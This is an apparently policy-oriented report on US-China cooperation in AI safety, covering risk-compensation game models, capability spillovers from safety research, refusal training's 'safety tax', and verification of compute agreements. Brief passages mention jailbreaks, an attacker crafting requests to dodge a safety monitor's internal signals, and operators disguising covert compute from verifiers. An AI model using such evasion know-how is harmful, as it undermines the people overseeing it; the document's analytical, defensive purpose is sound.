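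The calculation so far assumes that sharing caused all the extra use. If China's army was going to make 30 deployments anyway, American help would cut its expected failures from 0.6 to 0.3. RAND's objection is therefore strong only if poor reliability is what keeps Chinese commanders from deploying AI. The evidence on this is mixed. China's army wants AI that lets it act faster than its adversaries, but Xi also speaks of keeping AI under human control.

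Some American officials would oppose sharing AI safety work with China even if it led to fewer accidents, because dependable AI would make the Chinese military harder to deter or defeat.

### What models of technology races add

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), uses game theory to study when better safety backfires. It models two states racing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which rises by chance over time. In every round, a state can wait or use a version of the technology up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. But a state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs a higher risk of disaster than one that uses a version one level below, except at level 3, where the technology is completely safe.

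If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. If one side wins without a disaster, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the enmity between them. Both would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but the more hostile they are, the more risk they will take to avoid losing.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. What happens depends on how dangerous it is for a state to use its most powerful version:

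- When the risk of disaster is above about 20% per attempt, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both use only the cautious version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader uses the cautious version. If they draw level, both use the powerful one.
- Below about 17%, both use their most powerful version throughout.

A safety improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because both states would abandon their caution. A further cut from 16% to 8% would lower that chance, because both states would already have abandoned caution. Stafford and colleagues support RAND's worry about states that are holding back, but reject it for states that already use everything they have.

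In this model, greater hostility never lowers the overall risk, but it makes a safety improvement less likely to backfire, because hostile states are more willing to use their most dangerous systems anyway. As far as accidents are concerned, hostility therefore strengthens the case for sharing safety work, although American officials usually treat hostility as a reason to withhold such work.

Which description fits the US-China case probably depends on the system. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest safety improvement might persuade a government to field them too early. The researchers suggest that delaying sharing would sometimes be better, until the research can reduce the danger substantially.

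Better safeguards can also lead to wider use of commercial models. Anthropic first withheld Mythos, but safeguards that block sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology allowed it to release a version in June 2026. The wider use doesn't mean the total risk rose. Many Chinese developers, by contrast, already publish their models' weights, so a new safeguard would do less to widen access to their models.

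A related model, which Trager, Stafford and Dafoe also built, with two other researchers, is more reassuring. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that competitors in this model often respond to better safety by taking more risk, which can cancel out the benefit. But a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the model, safety improvements always reduce risk if developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can.

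The two models' results may differ partly because states in the first can choose from only a few versions. A small improvement can then lead a state to choose a much riskier version, when in reality it might take a smaller step. Neither model can show how Chinese commanders would behave. But together they suggest that risk compensation will more often reduce the benefit of sharing than turn it into a loss, except where distrust of a dangerous system is keeping a government from deploying it.

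*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the argument about relative advantage. When enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is reasonably effective, that state's best chance may be to gamble on immature technology. Catching up then lowers the risk of disaster, because the state can achieve the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the state is far behind, it tends to wait, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

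In a laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a simplified game are a poor substitute for governments, but the result makes it harder to assume that a wider American lead would be safer.

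China is capable, somewhat behind and on poor terms with the United States, which resembles the case of the dangerous laggard. That doesn't mean Washington should help China catch up, because doing so could lower the risk of shared disaster but raise the risk of losing the race, and American officials care about both. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to use an especially risky technology, may work better than changing the gap between them.

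### The case for engagement

Supporters of engagement point first to the dangers that the two countries share. In September 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the two nations were "vulnerable to the same AI risks" and should try to reduce miscalculation, according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that China's Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do, according to Robles and DiMolfetta's *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (2026). If a Chinese agent accidentally attacked an American water system, a six-month American lead in AI would do little to help the people who lost their water.

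Talks can also serve American intelligence needs. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

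Chu's argument should appeal to officials who care little for cooperation, but Chinese officials can use the same meetings to look for American weaknesses. They may have more to gain, because the leading American models are closed to them. The Americans could learn in person how Chinese officials judge their own country's models and what they would do if one failed, which nobody can find out from published weights.

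Personal contact matters most in a crisis. An official who receives a warning about a runaway AI system has to decide quickly whether it is honest. That is easier if she already knows the sender and how his agency works. RAND therefore favours engaging Chinese specialists now, even if the meetings only repeat points of agreement. It believes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety later. The benefits of such relationships are hard to demonstrate in advance, because they are built before anyone knows exactly what they will be for.

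MacCarthy and Schonander have a more specific programme. They would start with a short list of technical risks:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable output, such as defective code or mistaken advice, that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

For each of these, specialists would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the danger afterwards, including ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. MacCarthy and Schonander take the basic agenda from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, who proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that the two countries seek a shared understanding of risk and exchange best practices for reducing it. Red lines could follow once the two sides had built some trust.

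This goes well beyond what RAND considers prudent, because discussions between specialists about testing methods and containment could lead to leaks and risk compensation. As a safeguard, MacCarthy and Schonander would let each side decide what to reveal, but they say little about how an official should judge whether a method is safe to discuss.

### Competing and cooperating at once

It is possible to support safety talks while taking a hard line on China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls on technology exports so that the United States keeps the largest possible lead. He says that even escalating those controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He would keep the talks focused on safety and leave export controls out of them.

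Brundage and Werner reach a similar position with a different argument. They want the United States to compete hard while reassuring Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule. If China's leaders saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner thought Trump's taste for deals could help, since he might agree on a narrow common interest without asking China to share American values. Such a deal would still need verification, which they expect to rely on tracking the use of computing power.

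A deal might also trade knowledge for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because each side does better by keeping to it. MacCarthy and Schonander reject such bargains, at least for the current dialogue, and also say that Washington should not use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

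The agreement McGuire wants would do that, although it would also place modest limits on American models. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group told them that China regards Washington's zero-sum attitude as the main problem. He still expects some room for cooperation where the two countries' interests coincide.

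## Can safety research make a rival's AI more capable?

Some safety research has made AI models more capable. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn erratic text predictors into useful assistants. The evidence that other safety techniques improve capability is weaker, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it somewhat less capable. Chinese developers already know the published methods, so secrecy can protect only new results, probably for months rather than years.

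Bucknall and colleagues distinguish safety results that improve the best models everywhere from those that help a rival more than the leader. A method that saves computing power could help China more, because Chinese developers have less computing power.

RAND describes three ways that safety research can make AI more capable. Human feedback and cyberattack tests can each be used to improve capability as well as safety. A discovery about how models work may also suggest a better design.

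### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way whatever the raters value. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next piece of text. They called the result InstructGPT and built it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
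2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. From the rankings for 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the tuned model to score higher.

Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable and more expensive.) When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and they still chose it 71% of the time when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. On tasks where answers should draw only on a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information,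 compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

A small model that users prefer to one more than 100 times its size is very attractive to a company short of chips. But the raters judged answers to requests of the kind OpenAI's customers typed in, and a large model's answer gets low marks if it ignores the request, however much knowledge the model has. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge or was better at reasoning. The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

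Feedback training mostly brought out ability that GPT-3 already had. That is still a spillover, because companies and armies can do little with a model that doesn't follow instructions. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although its feedback training contained very little of either.

It is debatable how much of this counts as safety research, because the team wanted models to be helpful as well as honest and harmless, and customers pay mostly for helpfulness. The largest known spillover therefore came from a technique partly meant to make models more useful, so it is a poor guide to work that aims only at preventing harm.

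### Tests as training targets

Suppose each task in a cyberattack test requires the model to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden file, so that software can check whether it succeeded. A developer who obtains the test can have a model attempt each task many times, use the test's own scoring to reward successful attempts, and adjust the model to make them more likely.

Developers already use automatically scored tests to train models on harmless tasks. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that runs the programs a model writes and rewards the model when they produce the right output. A cyberattack test with automatic scoring would fit into the same procedure with little change.

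How much a rival would gain from a shared test depends on what the test contains. The rival's own experts can write ordinary hacking exercises, so sharing a set would save them only some time. Sharing would help more where few people know which tasks matter or how to recognise a correct answer. Worked solutions also give away much more than questions. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had taught to reason using about 1,000 worked examples. That training raised its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 41% to 63%.

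A rival could also use a test without training on it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer that wants a dangerous ability needs a way to tell whether its latest model has more of it, and that a good test provides a score to aim for.

Testing methods can also include elicitation techniques, which draw the best performance out of a model. Testers need them because a model that does poorly on a badly run test may still be dangerous. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive because such techniques can improve a model's performance. They see much less danger in sharing ways to test for false or biased answers, or general software for running tests.

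The mechanism by which a shared test could help a rival is sound, but neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues measure the size of the gain, so it remains uncertain.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, partly in the hope of checking whether a system is safe. RAND says their discoveries have also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases.

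One such path began with induction heads. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with everything before it. An induction head is a part of this mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current text and predicts that the same text will follow it again. If "Ms Okafor" has appeared once in a letter, the model will predict "Okafor" the next time "Ms" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued that this ability accounts for most of a transformer's skill at picking up patterns from its prompt.

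Attention needs a lot of computation for long texts, because the amount grows with the square of the text's length. State space models need less. They keep a running memory, and their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built a small test based on induction heads, in which a model had to recall what had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. Attention scored 100%, two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, and guessing would have scored 5%.

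The researchers concluded that the existing designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare items across a sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it also scored 100%. They then trained small models (about 125 million parameters each) on ordinary web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better.

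| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (existing design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the older design and the transformer, so the insight from interpretability clearly helped. With two attention layers each, H3 and the older design both beat the transformer, H3 by only slightly more, so most of the gain seems to have come from mixing two kinds of layer. The H3 hybrid could also generate text 2.4 times faster than a transformer, largely because of its more efficient running memory and new software for the chips.

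Later designers kept using small recall tasks. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites both the induction-heads paper and H3. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) sets out six small tasks for comparing designs, and three of the tasks test recall.

Fu and colleagues worked mostly at Stanford, but anyone who read the induction-heads paper could have done the same. As RAND notes, more efficient models are no safer, and they help developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies under chip controls. This kind of spillover is also the hardest to screen for. An official reviewing the induction-heads paper before publication would have found an explanation of how existing models work and no new architecture to withhold.

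Interpretability may help capability more directly in the future. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better elicitation among the possible uses that researchers should explore, and asks how to limit the field's harms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) focuses on a different danger, that an attacker who knows which internal signals a safety monitor checks could write requests that don't trigger them. It recommends withholding some detailed analyses but opposes restricting the research as a whole.

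### What refusal training costs

The most direct way to measure a spillover is to test a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method. Recent studies of this kind have mostly examined training models to refuse harmful requests, and have mostly found that it reduces their abilities.

Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained s1.1-32B for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples. In one version, the examples contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the examples came from a dataset called SafeChain and contained long reasoning before the refusal.

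| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points, making it less accurate than before it was trained to reason. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions.

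The loss in capability also depends on the model. A model already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science after training on the reasoned refusals. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek model, so they resembled what the tested model already produced. But the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 51% to 42%.

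SafeChain reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, which would be a spillover. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, but they used only 1,000 of SafeChain's examples, all of them harmful requests, which may partly explain the difference.

Other research also suggests that safety training can make a model less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to the survey, known remedies reduce the loss but don't remove it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer remedies, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

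In November 2026, Sun and colleagues claimed to have removed the tax altogether, on models ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their method compares two directions in which training could push the model: *s*, which improves safety, and *r*, which improves reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

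If *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), the safety step would set reasoning back by one unit. The dot product is −1, and the corrected step is (0, 2), which keeps the part that improves safety and drops the part that harms reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because it holds for very small steps and real training takes larger ones.

Sun and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and programming alongside safety, so their main result can't show whether the safety training was harmless by itself or whether the extra practice offset the damage. They also define the tax as a fall in reasoning performance and count a rise as no tax, so their measure can't detect a spillover.

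Refusal training currently offers a rival little that would make its AI more capable. A method for reducing the accuracy lost to safety training is a harder case. If it saves seven points of accuracy, a developer that would have done the training anyway gets a better model, while one that would have skipped it gains nothing. Washington presumably wants Chinese developers to do the training, and a smaller loss of accuracy gives them less reason to skip it.

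### What benchmark scores can and can't show

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of common safety benchmarks closely track general capability, but it doesn't show that half of safety research is really capability research.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety test. In the table, 100% would mean that the capability score and the safety test ranked the models identically, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

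| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Justified confidence, apart from accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

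(A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's safeguards.)

Ren and colleagues worried that a company could build a bigger model, watch its "safety" scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. A spillover runs in the opposite direction, from applying a safety method to a change in capability.

A correlation between safety and capability scores across models doesn't show that a safety method will raise capability. For example, three hypothetical models score 40, 60 and 80 on capability and 30, 50 and 70 on truthfulness, so the two scores are perfectly correlated. If a new method adds ten points to each model's truthfulness and nothing to its capability, the correlation is still perfect, even though the method has no spillover into capability. A method can also raise capability when the test it targets shows no correlation with capability across models.

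For example, the Brier score measures how close a model's stated probabilities come to the truth, and it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models in the study. But when researchers use it to compare ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, it may isolate the improvement they care about. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they say researchers often abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

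The study does give safety teams a reason to be careful about which scores they try to raise. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. They often used difficult question sets that, according to Ren and colleagues, mostly measure capability. Work on improving models' mathematics then came to be called scalable oversight too. A safety team that tries to raise its score on such question sets may well find a way to make models more capable, because that raises the score.

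### Robustness and safeguards against misuse

Robust models keep behaving as intended when conditions are unusual or someone tries to trick them. Scores on older robustness tests, which use confusing sentences or odd photographs, now correlate closely with general capability. The correlation was 98% for one test that uses natural photographs that are hard to classify. Work that improves these scores could plausibly make a model more capable overall.

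More capable models tended to be somewhat worse at resisting deliberate attack in all three jailbreak tests that Ren and colleagues used. The same was true of image classifiers facing small, calculated changes to pictures. These are also only correlations, but the researchers cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily raising their general ability. On this evidence, protecting a model against jailbreaks does not appear to make it more capable, although a military might use a more dependable system more often.

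Safeguards against misuse help a rival even less, because they remove abilities or block their use. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the training data, make a finished model "unlearn" it, or train the model to refuse. A Chinese developer that copied a weapons filter would have a model that knew less about weapons. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which filtering produced less harmful text and slightly worse language modelling.

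Sharing the tests for these safeguards requires more care. To check whether unlearning has worked, researchers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Ren and colleagues inverted its score so that models that answered fewer questions correctly were rated safer. A hostile developer could undo the inversion and train a model to answer more of them correctly. In a joint project, the Americans could therefore describe an unlearning method quite freely while keeping their most sensitive questions private.

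Many scientists think that developers could share much of their safety research without losing much competitive advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, made by people who attended a conference on cooperation, and it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Still, the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, whose employers would lose most if it were badly wrong.

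### Would Chinese researchers find the same things anyway?

Chinese researchers can use published methods without having to rediscover them. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. The company thus used a method derived from the best-known American safety technique and expected it to improve capability as well.

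Chinese teams also do their own safety research. Sun and colleagues, who include researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, published their remedy for the safety tax 20 months after the Georgia Tech team named the problem in reasoning models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compares how well 32 models withstand attempts to make them misbehave.

American researchers also use Chinese models. The models in the Georgia Tech experiments all started from Alibaba's Qwen, and some of the safety examples came from a DeepSeek model. If both countries stopped sharing models and safety data, American safety researchers would also lose material they use.

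The Chinese researchers solved a problem that Americans had described in public, using ideas published in both countries. A team without those clues would probably take longer, so this record doesn't quite prove that Chinese researchers would quickly work out something Americans had kept secret.

The reply is also stronger for some results than for others. Once researchers know that training a model for safety conflicts with training it for reasoning, removing the conflicting part of a training step is a fairly natural idea, and the mathematics is standard. But few people would have thought to look for induction heads. A result that depends on experiments with an unreleased American model, or on classified knowledge about weapons, would be even harder to reproduce.

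### How many months could secrecy buy?

According to Casper and colleagues, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the US and China, because OpenAI publishes some open models too, though many are Chinese, and a Chinese company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

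The value of withholding a result depends on how much it would help the rival and how soon the rival would get it anyway. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and already use a safety method that improves capability as much as a month of ordinary progress. If they share it, their lead falls to five months. If they keep it secret and Chinese researchers find it four months later, the lead falls to five months only then. If the method does nothing for capability, secrecy preserves no lead, and Chinese models go without the safeguard for those four months.

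If the 3-to-12-month estimate is right, a method that matters for general capability would seldom stay valuable as a secret for much more than a year. When an open model matches an older frontier model, its developer must have found, copied or done without the methods behind that model.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Chip shortages may account for part of the delay, in which case Chinese researchers learn the methods sooner than their models' scores suggest. But distillation lets a developer copy a model's ability without learning how its makers produced it. The Huawei researchers found that distillation may also systematically weaken a model's safety training, so a Chinese company might match an American model's skills within months but take much longer to match its safeguards.

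As RAND argues, a short delay would matter more if AI progress sped up. In the example, if the pace doubled, those four months would bring as much change as eight do now. This is a serious reason to protect an unpublished method that raises capability, but a much weaker reason to protect a refusal method or a filter for weapons data, since neither would make an AI more capable even if progress were faster.

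Secrecy has almost no benefit once work is published. In March 2022, OpenAI described how it built InstructGPT, and Chinese researchers can read the paper whether or not an American colleague is allowed to discuss it with them. But a conversation with the people who ran an experiment can still reveal details missing from the paper, such as which settings failed, and save a rival some weeks of trial and error.

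## Which kinds of safety work give away the least?

Agreeing on general safety procedures gives away the least, followed by research on ways to check each other's claims. Building shared tools and testing models together reveal more, especially when the tests concern weapons. This ranking comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who asked what a government would risk by working with a rival in each of these four areas.

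They considered four risks:

- **Raising the global frontier.** The work makes the best AI models more capable, including at harmful tasks.
- **Helping the rival more.** The rival gains more than the country that shares.
- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do, for example, researchers may have to describe their own country's networks in detail.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner plants a hidden flaw in a joint system or misuses resources lent for the project.

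The four areas are verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware without relying on trust. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use.

| Area | Raises the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
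|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: they confirm claims about a model and don't improve it | Minimal: both sides can agree in advance what to check | Minimal to moderate: some methods require knowledge of the other side's hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides can keep to what they already know | Minimal: authors can leave out national security details | Minimal: nobody handles a working AI system |
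| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help ordinary AI research | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use the tools too, though its partners may notice | Moderate: builders may have to describe existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or tamper with code |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they include ways to draw out a model's abilities, but ordinary development matters far more | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist secrets | Minimal to moderate: access to a model creates openings, though a partner would struggle to use them unnoticed |

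These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how much past projects had leaked or set a threshold between "minimal" and "moderate". They left the benefits of each area for later research and didn't advise governments to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. Five of the paper's 22 authors also worked on a large Oxford study of AI verification, so they may be inclined to think well of that area.

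Each area also covers very different projects. A test for biased answers and a test for nuclear weapons knowledge are both evaluations, but only the second could reveal how to build a bomb.

### Why protocols and verification rate best

Protocols give away little because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Two governments can also agree on an outcome, such as being able to shut down a runaway agent quickly, without describing how their companies would achieve it. But people learn little from each other if they discuss only what they all know already.

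Countries can still use protocols to gain an advantage. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to prefer international standards to their own. Bucknall and colleagues consider abuses of this rule exceptional, but write that Chinese actors have pushed through international standards largely by themselves, then used the rule as cover for imposing them on foreign companies in China.

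Verification research gives away relatively little because it tests claims that someone has already made. Checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset reveals only whether the claim is true, while trying to find out what data the developer used may reveal something valuable. Similarly, a method for measuring how much computing power a training run used doesn't improve the model.

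Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is a partial exception because it can reveal properties of the system that its developers didn't know about. But existing methods can't verify language models, so this risk is small for now.

Cooperation on verification also has a particular advantage, because a government is more likely to trust a method that its own scientists helped design. Chinese and Western researchers have started working on verification together. A joint paper published in November 2026 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders.

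Developing a verification method reveals much less than using it in a working data centre. In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that countries couldn't yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. They think countries can already share knowledge of AI risks if the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

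### What inspectors learn

A country can check a rival's claims by sending inspectors. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI risk, suggests that they could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and audit security. But inspectors who audit a data centre's security also learn how to break into it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even inspectors who came only to confirm the amount of computing power could learn about the installed hardware and its weaknesses.

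Negotiators can narrow what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph one another's territory from the air, limits what they can see by fixing the cameras' resolution in advance.

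None of these measures fully solves the problem. Inspectors still have to walk through the building to reach a randomly chosen rack. Separate sites do little for data centres that already exist, and they don't help if armed forces run secret work in commercial data centres.

Inspections may nevertheless be unavoidable in the next few years, because the technical alternatives aren't ready. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers as two other methods that rely on people. Both are fairly simple to start, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

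### Checks that stay outside the chips

Bucknall and colleagues suggest using checks that work regardless of which chips a data centre contains, so that neither side has to disclose details of its hardware. For example, engineers could fit devices to the data centre's cables or power supply.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed such a check for network traffic. It works as follows:

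1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the data. This is a short code that changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically work back from it to the original.
3. The foreign verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and can watch everything that the gateway sends to the verifier.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result without showing the data to the verifier.

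The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one in every 1,000 records is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many records there are, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

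Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the design has large gaps. It makes the results of secret work hard to smuggle out but doesn't directly prevent the work, and it can't find undeclared data centres. It also can't stop people hiding messages in the requests that users send to a model. Someone also has to monitor the building to make sure no cable bypasses the gateway, which brings back some of the problems of inspection.

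Power meters reveal even less than hashes, but they also prove less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter can't confirm that the declared work ran. The operator also controls the chips' speed, number formats and idle behavior, all of which could help disguise extra work.

A verifier could check a computation by repeating it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can be reproduced bit for bit if the operator discloses a few key settings. But repeating a computation normally requires the model, which is what the operator most wants to protect. For this reason, Cankaya and colleagues' plan needs a secure facility, and Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to build small trusted clusters of this kind.

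A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else, could in principle remove the need for such a facility. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these proofs are too inefficient for large training runs.

### Hidden flaws in joint tools

A government that helps write verification software could insert a flaw that later lets it break the rules and still pass the checks. Shared testing software has the same weakness. A partner in a shared research cluster could use it for a weapons project, although Bucknall and colleagues think the other members would have a fair chance of noticing.

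The main proposed remedy is to develop the tools in public and pay rewards to people who find flaws. This should work reasonably well for software, since experts in both countries can read the code. But the rewards mostly attract honest people, and an intelligence agency that finds a useful flaw may well keep it secret.

Open development works less well for hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to use published designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the security processors that would guard AI chips. A published design shows what a chip should contain, but a factory can build something else. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Engineers also can't repair this kind of tampering once the chip is in use. Baker and colleagues also list the problem of comparing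 a scanned chip with its published design.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by having each side rely on its own equipment and watch the signals that the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The extra equipment makes the system more complicated, but this seems a more realistic basis for cooperation between rivals than a chip they both trust.

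### Sharing results but not methods

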